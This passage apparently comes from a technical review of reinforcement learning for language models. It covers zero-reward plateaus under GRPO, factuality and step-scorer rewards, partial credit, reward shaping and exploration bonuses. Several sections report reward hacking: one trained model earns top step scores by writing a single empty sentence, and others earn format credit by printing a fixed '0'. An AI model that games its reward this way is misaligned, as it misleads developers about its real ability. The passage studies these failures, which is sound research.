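| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

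These are large gains, but the mathematics problems received ordinary GRPO with no factuality reward, so much of the improvement in mathematics would probably have happened without FSPO. Li and Ng also made a more useful comparison, with plain GRPO on the same data, for the Qwen base model on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. On both, FSPO's accuracy stayed higher during training than that of GRPO or of a version with the factuality reward but no sign adjustment. They present these comparisons only as curves, without final numbers. Using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and brought no further gain on HaluEval-QA.

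### Can FSPO free a stuck model?

Li and Ng argue that training can leave the spurious optimum because a supported or contradicted sentence always has a nonzero advantage, even in a wrong answer. But their rule does not guarantee a nonzero advantage, because the sign adjustment multiplies $A_i$ by +1 or −1, which gives 0 when $A_i$ is 0.

Only the factuality term in the reward can therefore restore the signal, by making $A_i$ nonzero when every answer is wrong. Suppose four wrong rollouts have average factuality scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Supported sentences in the first and last rollouts become more likely and contradicted ones less likely, which would not happen under GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The two middle rollouts have no effect, even if they contain several supported and contradicted sentences.

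FSPO works best on a model that fails in varied ways, because a group of rollouts that all have the same average factuality gives no signal. This is a particular problem for a confidently wrong model, whose rollouts are nearly identical and tend to get nearly identical scores.

Adding factual sentences does not necessarily lead to a right answer, either. A rollout that copies true but irrelevant sentences from the passages and then answers wrongly can earn $0 + 1 = 1$. One that answers correctly with only neutral sentences also earns $1 + 0 = 1$, or less if it includes a single contradicted sentence. Training could therefore replace one bad behavior with another, although supported sentences will often be relevant.

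Li and Ng did not measure how many all-fail groups FSPO turned into mixed ones, or how often the trained model solved a question that the starting model had always failed. FSPO improved average scores in their experiments, but the gains could have come entirely from questions that the models already answered correctly some of the time.

The paper's evidence that outcome rewards cause hallucination is also weaker than it first appears. In all six pairs of models it compares, the reasoning model hallucinates more. But four of the six reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learned by supervised fine-tuning on text from DeepSeek-R1. That training used no outcome rewards, so a stuck policy gradient cannot explain their errors. The TruthfulQA score fell from 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 6.9% for its distilled counterpart. It fell less, from 53.0% to 45.2%, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1,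 which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning.

Some of these errors may not be hallucinations. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. It probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. The untrained Qwen and Llama models also scored below 50%, so part of FSPO's gain on this test may come from better formatting.

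### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

A developer who trusts the answer checker more than the step scorer can use the scorer only where the checker provides no signal, as *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and switches to scores from a process reward model when every answer is wrong. All-correct groups still produce no update.

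Such groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct rollout on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of the problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of GRPO through the data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

In an all-fail group, VeriGate gives each step $j$ of rollout $i$ the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps. It then subtracts the average of all these sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The idea is that a step deserves credit for the good steps that follow it.

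The sum also depends on how many steps are left. A wrong answer with two steps that score 0.9 each has a sum of 1.8, which is lower than the 2.0 for a wrong answer with four steps that score 0.5 each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step answer: sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Advantage | +0.98 | −0.73 | – | – |
| Four-step answer: sum | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | +1.36 | +0.41 | −0.54 | −1.49 |

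The first step of the four-step answer gets the largest advantage, even though its score is lower. The rule tends to make early steps more likely and final steps less likely. Discouraging the last step of a wrong answer may be useful, but the rule also favors long answers.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages do not change if every sum for a prompt rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. They argue that this prevents a common way of gaming the scorer. But the proof does not cover a writing style that raises the score of every step by the same amount, because that raises the sums of early steps more than those of late ones.

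The headline result is an average relative improvement of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the average score over the six tests rose by about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The table gives averages for the smaller model.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| One step-based score per answer, on all groups | 10.0% |
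| One step-based score per answer, only on all-fail groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting step scores to all-fail groups matters most. Both ways of using the scores beat GRPO with that restriction and did worse than GRPO without it. More than two-thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO comes from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. VeriGate's advantage over Dr. GRPO, a better baseline that also lacks step scores and averaged 26.6%, is small.

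To study the zero-reward case directly, the researchers collected 2,969 MATH problems on which every rollout failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained new models only on those. The reward from the answer checker stayed close to zero with GRPO, with step scores alone and with VeriGate, so scoring the steps did not teach the models to solve these problems.

On the general tests, VeriGate trained on this hard subset scored 68.0% on GSM8K and 35.0% on MATH-500, against 49.4% and 20.0% for GRPO. Training on step scores alone gave similar results, 64.5% and 36.4%. Step scores may therefore help a model with easier problems even when it makes no visible progress on the problems it trains on. The comparison does not include the starting model, so some of the gap could come from general habits such as finishing within the length limit.

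Agrawal and colleagues also report that VeriGate reduces the share of zero-reward prompts faster than GRPO does, but the graph they cite instead plots the share of responses whose step scores exceed a cutoff. It is therefore still unclear whether VeriGate gets models out of the zero-reward state, and the results on the hard subset suggest that it often does not.

### Better updates can cost too much

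Process rewards may still be worthwhile on problems that the model sometimes solves, where they can show which steps mattered. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests this in 1,668 runs on six models with at most 4 billion parameters. Its main comparison gives each method the same budget of generated tokens, including those it later discards.

Most of the runs with process rewards trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on hard MATH problems, using a Monte Carlo reward computed from five cuts per rollout. With four continuations per cut, 91% of generated tokens went to continuations. The budget allowed 584 updates with GRPO and 50 with the Monte Carlo reward.

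| Comparison with outcome-only GRPO | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equal number of updates | +1.5 |
| Equal training time | −7.8 |
| Equal generated tokens | −14.3 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because generating continuations takes little time compared with training on text. Generating one continuation per cut instead of four also narrows the gap, to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time.

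The study also gave four versions of the Monte Carlo reward as much training time as GRPO needed to use its whole token budget. All four trailed GRPO, the two closest by 1.1 points and one that also trained on the continuations by 5.2. Replacing the continuations with a small predictor of success avoided most of the extra computation, but at equal training time its two forms still ended 1.2 and 0.7 points behind GRPO.

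The Monte Carlo credits pointed in a useful direction. The researchers removed the part of each update that reweighting whole answers could have produced, and compared the rest with an independent estimate of the true gradient. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Shuffling the step credits at random within each answer reduced it to −0.01.

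Close alignment with the reference gradient did not guarantee good training. In a separate set of runs with a higher learning rate, giving the Monte Carlo credits a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points even at an equal number of updates. The updates stayed closely aligned while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Entropy rose, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a small weight. The researchers think that training optimized the credits too strongly.

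The models in this study already solved many of the problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at about 41% accuracy with GRPO and 26% with the Monte Carlo reward. The study therefore shows that this way of assigning credit rarely justifies the extra computation when outcome rewards work, but it provides little evidence about prompts where outcome rewards give no signal. On those prompts, the Monte Carlo reward would require the same computation, and nearly all the sampled continuations would fail.

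### Choosing prompts instead of scoring steps

The same study found a more efficient way to use computation. Before each update, a small predictor estimates the model's chance of success on each of 24 candidate prompts. The trainer uses the six whose estimates are nearest to 50%, plus two random ones. Choosing prompts this way requires no extra generated text.

Prompt selection helped two of the six models. With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8. With the same training time, they gained 1.0 and 0.5. Choosing prompts at random from the same 24 candidates did not produce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the main set of problems.

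The gains appeared mostly where the average candidate prompt had a predicted success rate below 50%. There, choosing prompts near 50% moves training towards easier problems and away from all-fail groups. Where the average is above 50%, the same rule moves training towards harder problems, and did not help. This explanation correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests. In two of the tests, the researchers selected prompts with predicted success rates near 25% instead of 50%, and the gain disappeared on both models.

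Prompt selection mainly speeds up early learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 at twice the budget. GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of prompt selection on both models, so a well-tuned baseline gets most of the benefit. Prompt selection also avoids stuck problems, so it can help with them only if practice on easier problems improves skills that the hard ones need.

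### When the model games the step scorer

A learned step scorer can give a signal on a problem the policy never solves, because it applies what it learned from other solutions. But it may score a step highly for the wrong reasons, and when none of the policy's answers are correct, nothing counteracts the scorer's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

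Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with step scores as the only reward. The model solved almost none of these problems, so this setup is close to the zero-reward plateau. With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%.

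The second model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen scorer checks each step for errors, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole answer. A sentence with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors, so it gets the highest score. The textbook's logarithmic reward could have the same weakness if a developer added up the rewards for each step, because each additional step can only lower the total.

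With the Skywork scorer, the model instead wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. The researchers measured how much of its reward came from style by having its answers to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so style accounts for 43% of the increase. The other 57% remained after rephrasing but is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

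In tests without any training, inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with the Qwen scorer but only 0.15 with the larger Skywork scorer. Removing the question lowered it by just 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork, so the scores cannot depend much on whether the solution answers the question.

VeriGate uses the same Qwen scorer but applies it only to all-fail groups, which seems to reduce gaming without eliminating the risk. Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained models' answers with a second scorer, Math-Shepherd. The model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 on the Qwen scorer but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the Qwen scorer in particular. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The reduction in gaming did not increase the share of correct answers, which was 1.7% with step scores alone and 1.6% with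 VeriGate.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. In general reasoning, they found it hard to define what counts as one step and harder to judge whether a step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. They also objected that these models, like other learned reward models, can be gamed and take extra resources to retrain. They still found them useful for ranking finished answers, where the policy does not train against them.

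## Does partial credit help, and what new traps does it make?

A developer can score the whole answer, rather than its steps, so that some wrong answers score higher than others. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide learning. The developer can score a program by the share of unit tests it passes, a text by how close it comes to a known target, and a mathematical solution by the milestones it reaches. Some developers also give credit just for using the right format.

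Partial credit usually provides a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Making the credit smaller doesn't weaken that signal under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four wrong answers earns 0.1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the answer with credit and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if the first had been correct. Partial credit helps only if answers with more credit bring the model closer to correct ones.

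### What a guarantee would require

Extra rewards can make the wrong behavior optimal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because each lap earned the reward again.

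Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation $s$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, driving away costs as much as driving closer earned, so a lap earns nothing. Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate terms cancel:

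$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final situation has a potential of 0, shaping changes the total reward of every episode by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence this number, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of shaping guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

The guarantee does little to help a stuck language model. The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, which is the prompt, so every rollout in a group gets the same amount, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. A group in which every rollout fails still has zero advantages. Giving the extra reward token by token doesn't help either. With $\gamma = 1$, it changes the total reward still to come after the text $s_t$ by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which acts as a baseline and leaves the expected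 gradient unchanged.

Partial credit restores the signal by giving different wrong answers different total rewards, which potential-based shaping rules out. These differences can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy solves half of its problems and scores 0 on the rest, while another solves none but always earns 0.6. Partial credit favors the second policy, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5, although right-or-wrong grading favors the first.

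### Closeness to a known target

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a study from the University of Washington, tested when partial credit can replace missing successes. In one task, a model had to produce an exact 14-word movie quote about a box of chocolates. The binary reward was zero unless the output contained the quote, with a deduction for extra text. The alternative was based on edit distance $D$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the target:

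$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the longer string.

The table shows how often each model produced the quote before and after training, based on 10,000 samples for the starting and binary-reward figures.

| Model | Before training | After binary reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
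| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the binary reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. The edit-distance reward made the largest difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which had mostly failed to learn with the binary reward.

The researchers also changed the starting probabilities directly by fine-tuning one version of each model to produce the quote more often and another to avoid it. The versions tuned to produce the quote started between 8% and 43% and reached 92% to 100% with the binary reward. The versions tuned to avoid it started at 0% and stayed there under both rewards. Among versions of Qwen3-1.7B that already produced the quote fairly often, training with edit distance led to fewer exact matches than binary training, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the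 exact quote.

The other task was one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each rollout for five milestones. Setting up a correct method earned 0.05, as did finding the relations between $x$ and $y$. Applying the bounds earned 0.10, counting one case correctly earned 0.15, and subtracting the duplicate earned 0.25. The correct answer earned 1, and the near-miss answer 118 earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues made later milestones worth more because equal credit might teach the model to stop after a few steps. They also deducted 0.3 for repetitive reasoning and 0.5 for leaving the final answer out of its box.

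The table shows how often three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 128 samples.

| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After binary reward | After milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model combined pieces of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the one used for fine-tuning, so milestone credit did more than make it copy memorized text.

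Clay and colleagues conclude that dense and accurate rewards can teach behavior that the starting model almost never shows. But their largest gains came from models with starting success rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, where some rollouts succeed by chance. No model that started at 0% improved. The starting rate doesn't fully explain whether training succeeds, since training with binary rewards worked from 3.5% on the quote but not from 3.9% on the AIME problem.

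The model that the researchers had fine-tuned away from 117 raised its average milestone reward to about 0.6 without ever answering correctly. They interpret this as relearning the intermediate reasoning, but the model may instead have become stuck on partial credit. The first four milestones add up to only 0.35, and completing the fifth normally gives 117, whereas a model that always answered 118 would earn exactly 0.6.

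Edit distance and milestones compare an answer with a target that the developer already knows, so they can provide a signal before any rollout succeeds, as long as some wrong answers come closer to the target than others. Monte Carlo step rewards provide a signal only when some continuations succeed.

The experiment with milestones covers one problem, used for both training and testing, and its milestones come from a known solution. It doesn't show that a developer could write equally useful milestones for thousands of problems, or for an unsolved one. Edit distance is even more limited, because it compares spelling. If the target is Canberra, Melbourne scores 0.22 and Sydney 0.125, although they are equally wrong.

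### Partial credit first, the true reward afterwards

Programming problems come with tests, so developers can give partial credit without writing milestones. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of credit on problems their starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry colored tapes. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the HAS family, a program must accept a tape if it contains a given pattern of colors and reject it otherwise.

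Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on the HAS puzzles. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 of them, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and compared three rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 only for passing every test | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 only for passing every test | Under 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

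The share of tests passed is a poor final goal here because a program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct. But the warm-up produced enough correct programs for binary training to continue. At a success rate of 0.5%, the 768 rollouts in a step contain about four correct programs. Since the puzzles are variations on one task, a success on one can help with the others.

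Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking. It resembles the escape from the plateau in the two-answer example. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and in the smaller model on another puzzle family. The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family, where the share of tests passed rose modestly and then leveled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

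Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from switching rewards on more ordinary programming problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, they trained three models for 768 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, using GRPO and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. The table gives average scores on two sets of test problems.

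| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary reward | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary reward | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

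In the first row's setup, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage later disappeared. Switching from partial credit to the binary reward after 256 steps gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

These models already solved many problems, so the binary reward had successes to reinforce from the start. This probably explains much of the difference from HAS. But partial credit also did little for the problems that remained unsolved. Of 3,521 training problems, the models trained with the two GRPO rewards both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Only one model solved each of the remaining 97, with an almost even split between the two.

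### When passing more tests is not progress

A lack of variation in the scores does not explain these results. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, Li and colleagues found at least three different scores in 77.5%. They conclude that the share of tests passed is an unreliable measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program can pass every small test with a method that will never work on large ones, while a program with the right method and one small bug may fail nearly every test. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from such programs often point in different directions and largely cancel.

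*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that easy tests outnumber hard ones. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the easy tests gets 0.9, while one that passes the hard test and five easy ones gets 0.6. Training then favors the first program, even if the second contains an idea the first one lacks. In the paper's experiments, this reward left far fewer groups without a signal than the binary reward did, but the final model was less accurate.

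VeRPO divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with similar pass rates. In the example, the nine easy tests together count as much as the hard one, so the first program scores 1 and the second about 1.56. VeRPO also gives rarely passed tests extra weight and adds a separate advantage for passing every test. It improved pass@1 by up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods it was compared with.

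Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight and saw no improvement, with a pass@1 of 40.4%. Their weights came from other models' pass rates, whereas VeRPO recalculates its weights from the current model's rollouts and also keeps the true reward. Either difference could explain why VeRPO did better, but no weighting can reward progress on a test that every rollout fails.

### A trap with three answers

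Partial credit can slow learning even when a fully correct answer earns the most. Suppose a model can give a right answer worth 1, a partly right answer worth 0.6 or a wrong answer worth 0, with starting probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 89.9%. With exact gradients, as in the two-answer example, each answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward minus the average reward, which starts at 0.061. The right answer's score initially rises at a rate of $0.001 \times 0.939 \approx 0.0009$, while the partly right answer's rises at $0.1 \times 0.539 \approx 0.054$, about 57 times as fast.

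After about 22 units of time, the partly right answer has a probability of 90%. The average reward is then approaching 0.6, so the right answer's advantage shrinks to about 0.4. The partly right answer's probability keeps rising while the other two fall, and the right answer drops to about 0.005% before it starts to recover. At that low point, only about one in 2,500 groups of eight answers would contain the right one.

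The table shows how long the right answer takes to reach 50% with exact gradients. In both rows, the partly right answer starts at 10%.

| Starting probability of the right answer | Partly right answer earns 0 | Partly right answer earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 580 | about 54,000 |
| 0.01% | about 5,700 | about 5.6 million |

Making the right answer ten times rarer multiplies the time needed to learn that answer by about 100 with partial credit, compared with about 10 without it. The model eventually escapes the partly right answer, so that answer is not a true local optimum here. But the model can stay stuck there for much longer than it would have on the original plateau.

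Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Rewarding a mediocre answer can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the right answer's starting probability $p$ is small enough. Learning the right answer then takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, compared with at most $1/p$ when the mediocre answer gets the lowest reward. Their theorem assumes exact gradients and answers that share no features, so reinforcing one does not directly raise another's score.

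This assumption matters because partial credit is most useful when partly right answers resemble right ones. Shang and colleagues show that if the two share features, reinforcing the partly right answer need not block the right one. If their features conflict, the delay gets longer, and the model may never reach the right answer. For example, a quote with one wrong word shares nearly everything with the correct quote, but a brute-force program may share very little with an efficient one.

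According to the same analysis, a mistaken reward has little effect if the answer is very improbable or still earns less than average. Giving a common but mediocre answer too little reward can speed up learning by keeping the model away from it. Learning can slow down if a bad answer gets too much reward, even when the right answer still earns more.

To test this on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the binary reward. When it initially followed each about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, the model quickly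 learned both instructions with partial credit despite a large initial difference, while the binary reward failed. A large initial difference is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine which reward will work better.

### Credit for form

Format credit is especially prone to this trap because good form is often much easier to learn than a right answer. *Agnostics* (2025), a study of training models to write code in many programming languages, gave Qwen3 4B a reward of 0.2 during training for Lua programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. Some of the resulting programs ignored the problem and just printed a fixed string such as "0". The models trained with this partial credit did worse on Lua problems than a version trained on Fortran without it.

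The reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) could create a similar incentive. A program earns 0.2 for valid Python syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints "0" for every problem therefore earns at least 0.6.

Multiplying the parts of a reward instead of adding them is one way to reduce this incentive. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a video model to solve mazes. They multiply a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for avoiding walls, so a path that does well on only one of them earns little.

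Credit for form can still be useful when a model must learn to gather information before answering. In *Call Neighbours Yourself*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train models to classify an item in a network, such as an article linked to other articles. The model can read a neighboring item in full before it answers. Most early answers are wrong, so the researchers designed a reward that scores some failures higher than others.

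| Final answer | What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Used valid commands | 1.0 |
| Right | Used invalid commands | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Used valid commands and read a neighbor | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Used valid commands but read no neighbor | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Used invalid commands but gave an answer | 0.1 |
| Anything else | | 0 |

In an all-fail group, this reward trains the model to use the commands and read a neighbor, but not to tell which neighbor is useful or which answer is right. Once every failed rollout earns 0.3, the rewards in the group are uniform again and its advantages return to zero. The model will then be stuck again unless it has already found some right answers.

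The order of the rewards mattered more than their exact sizes. Changing the lower five values to 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 left accuracy about the same on two test sets. But replacing the 0.3 and 0.2 with 0, while keeping the 0.1, made the model try to read 13.7 neighbors per rollout instead of 2.3, and it answered in only 25% of rollouts, down from 99.6%. This change gave a wrong answer with invalid commands a higher reward than a wrong answer with valid ones, so the reward favored invalid commands whenever every answer was wrong.

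## Do exploration bonuses find the missing answers?

An exploration bonus is extra reward for answers that are uncertain, unusual or different from one another. It could help a stuck model find correct answers it has never sampled. It could also keep training from narrowing the range of answers the model already gives. There is good evidence that some bonuses reduce this narrowing, but very little that they help a model find answers it had never given.

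### Why more randomness is rarely enough

In a small game, random moves often lead to a reward. If each turn offers four moves and one sequence of five moves wins, random play wins about once in 1,000 attempts. Long answers are much harder to find this way. Suppose a solution needs ten specific choices, and the model makes each with a probability of 5%. It makes all ten about once in ten trillion attempts. Doubling each probability makes success about 1,000 times as likely, but still only one in ten billion.

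Extra randomness also makes mistakes more likely in the easy parts of an answer. A sampling temperature of $T$ divides every token's score by $T$ before the softmax. If each choice is between two tokens, a temperature of 1.34 raises a 5% chance to 10%, but it also lowers a 99% chance to 96.9%. If the solution also contains 1,000 routine tokens that the model gets right 99% of the time, the higher temperature makes a fully correct answer about three million times rarer overall. This calculation exaggerates the harm because a model can recover from some mistakes, but the loss grows with every routine token, while the gain comes only from the ten hard choices.

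An entropy bonus has a similar weakness. It adds $\alpha H$ to the expected reward, where $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ is the bonus's weight. Its derivative with respect to a token's score is

$$\alpha\,\pi_v\,(-\ln \pi_v - H)$$

In the capital of Australia example, the bonus changes the scores in proportion to −0.27 for Sydney, +0.16 for Melbourne and +0.11 for Canberra. This makes Sydney less dominant, but it raises Melbourne more than Canberra because the bonus contains no information about which is right. For an answer with a very small probability $p$, the bonus's effect is roughly proportional to $p \ln(1/p)$, so it shrinks almost as fast as the reward gradient. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *CDE* that the bonus at each step depends on the whole distribution and not on the token the model draws, so it does not single out confident mistakes.

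Neither higher temperatures nor entropy bonuses have done well in tests. None that Razin and colleagues tried beat their default settings. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that results on reasoning models depend heavily on the weight given to the entropy bonus. In small pilot runs for *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), an entropy bonus matched a novelty bonus but was less stable. Methods that added entropy to the advantages fell below the baseline in those runs. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues that training should sustain entropy in successful answers and reduce it in failed ones.

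### How training narrows a model's answers

Policy-gradient training can reduce variety even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove this for models that find paths through a graph. Suppose $n$ next steps are all correct and have scores $f_1, \ldots, f_n$. The KL divergence between an even split and the model's distribution is

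$$\ln \sum_k e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k f_k - \ln n$$

Every step earns 1, so under plain REINFORCE the average change in each score is zero. But each update raises the score of whichever step the model took. The divergence is a convex function of the scores, so random changes with a mean of zero increase it on average. Variety therefore tends to keep falling with no gain in accuracy.

Under GRPO, this drift would stop at perfect accuracy, but until then correct answers that the model doesn't sample can still lose probability.

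Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but ended up giving only one path for each. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as its paths became less varied. A KL penalty preserved several paths but limited training accuracy. Q-learning, which learns the value of each possible next step, preserved variety without limiting training accuracy when it also received rewards for individual steps.

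The narrowing also spreads to problems that the model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared GRPO training with drawing the same number of samples from the unchanged starting model. On problems with no correct answer so far, the model in training had tried fewer different answers. These problems had given it no reward signal, so the change must have come mostly from training on other problems. By the end, the trained model had solved fewer of the training problems than the starting model had. A bonus that only preserves variety could therefore still help with a hard problem, by preventing training on other problems from making correct answers to it even rarer.

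### Counting final answers

A count-based bonus pays more for answers that the model has given less often. Counting whole solutions is not practical, because nearly every one is worded differently. Dai and colleagues tried grouping solutions by a numerical summary of their content, but most fell into the same few groups. Song and colleagues count only the final answers, because their starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If a model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

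$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

If the model has answered Sydney 100 times and Melbourne 25 times, their bonuses are 0.1 and 0.2. A new answer gets a bonus of 1, whether it is correct, like Canberra, or wrong, like Perth. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and adds it after computing GRPO's advantages, so it still applies when every answer is wrong. To keep the model from just printing unusual answers, the bonus update changes the probabilities of the reasoning tokens but not those of the final answer.

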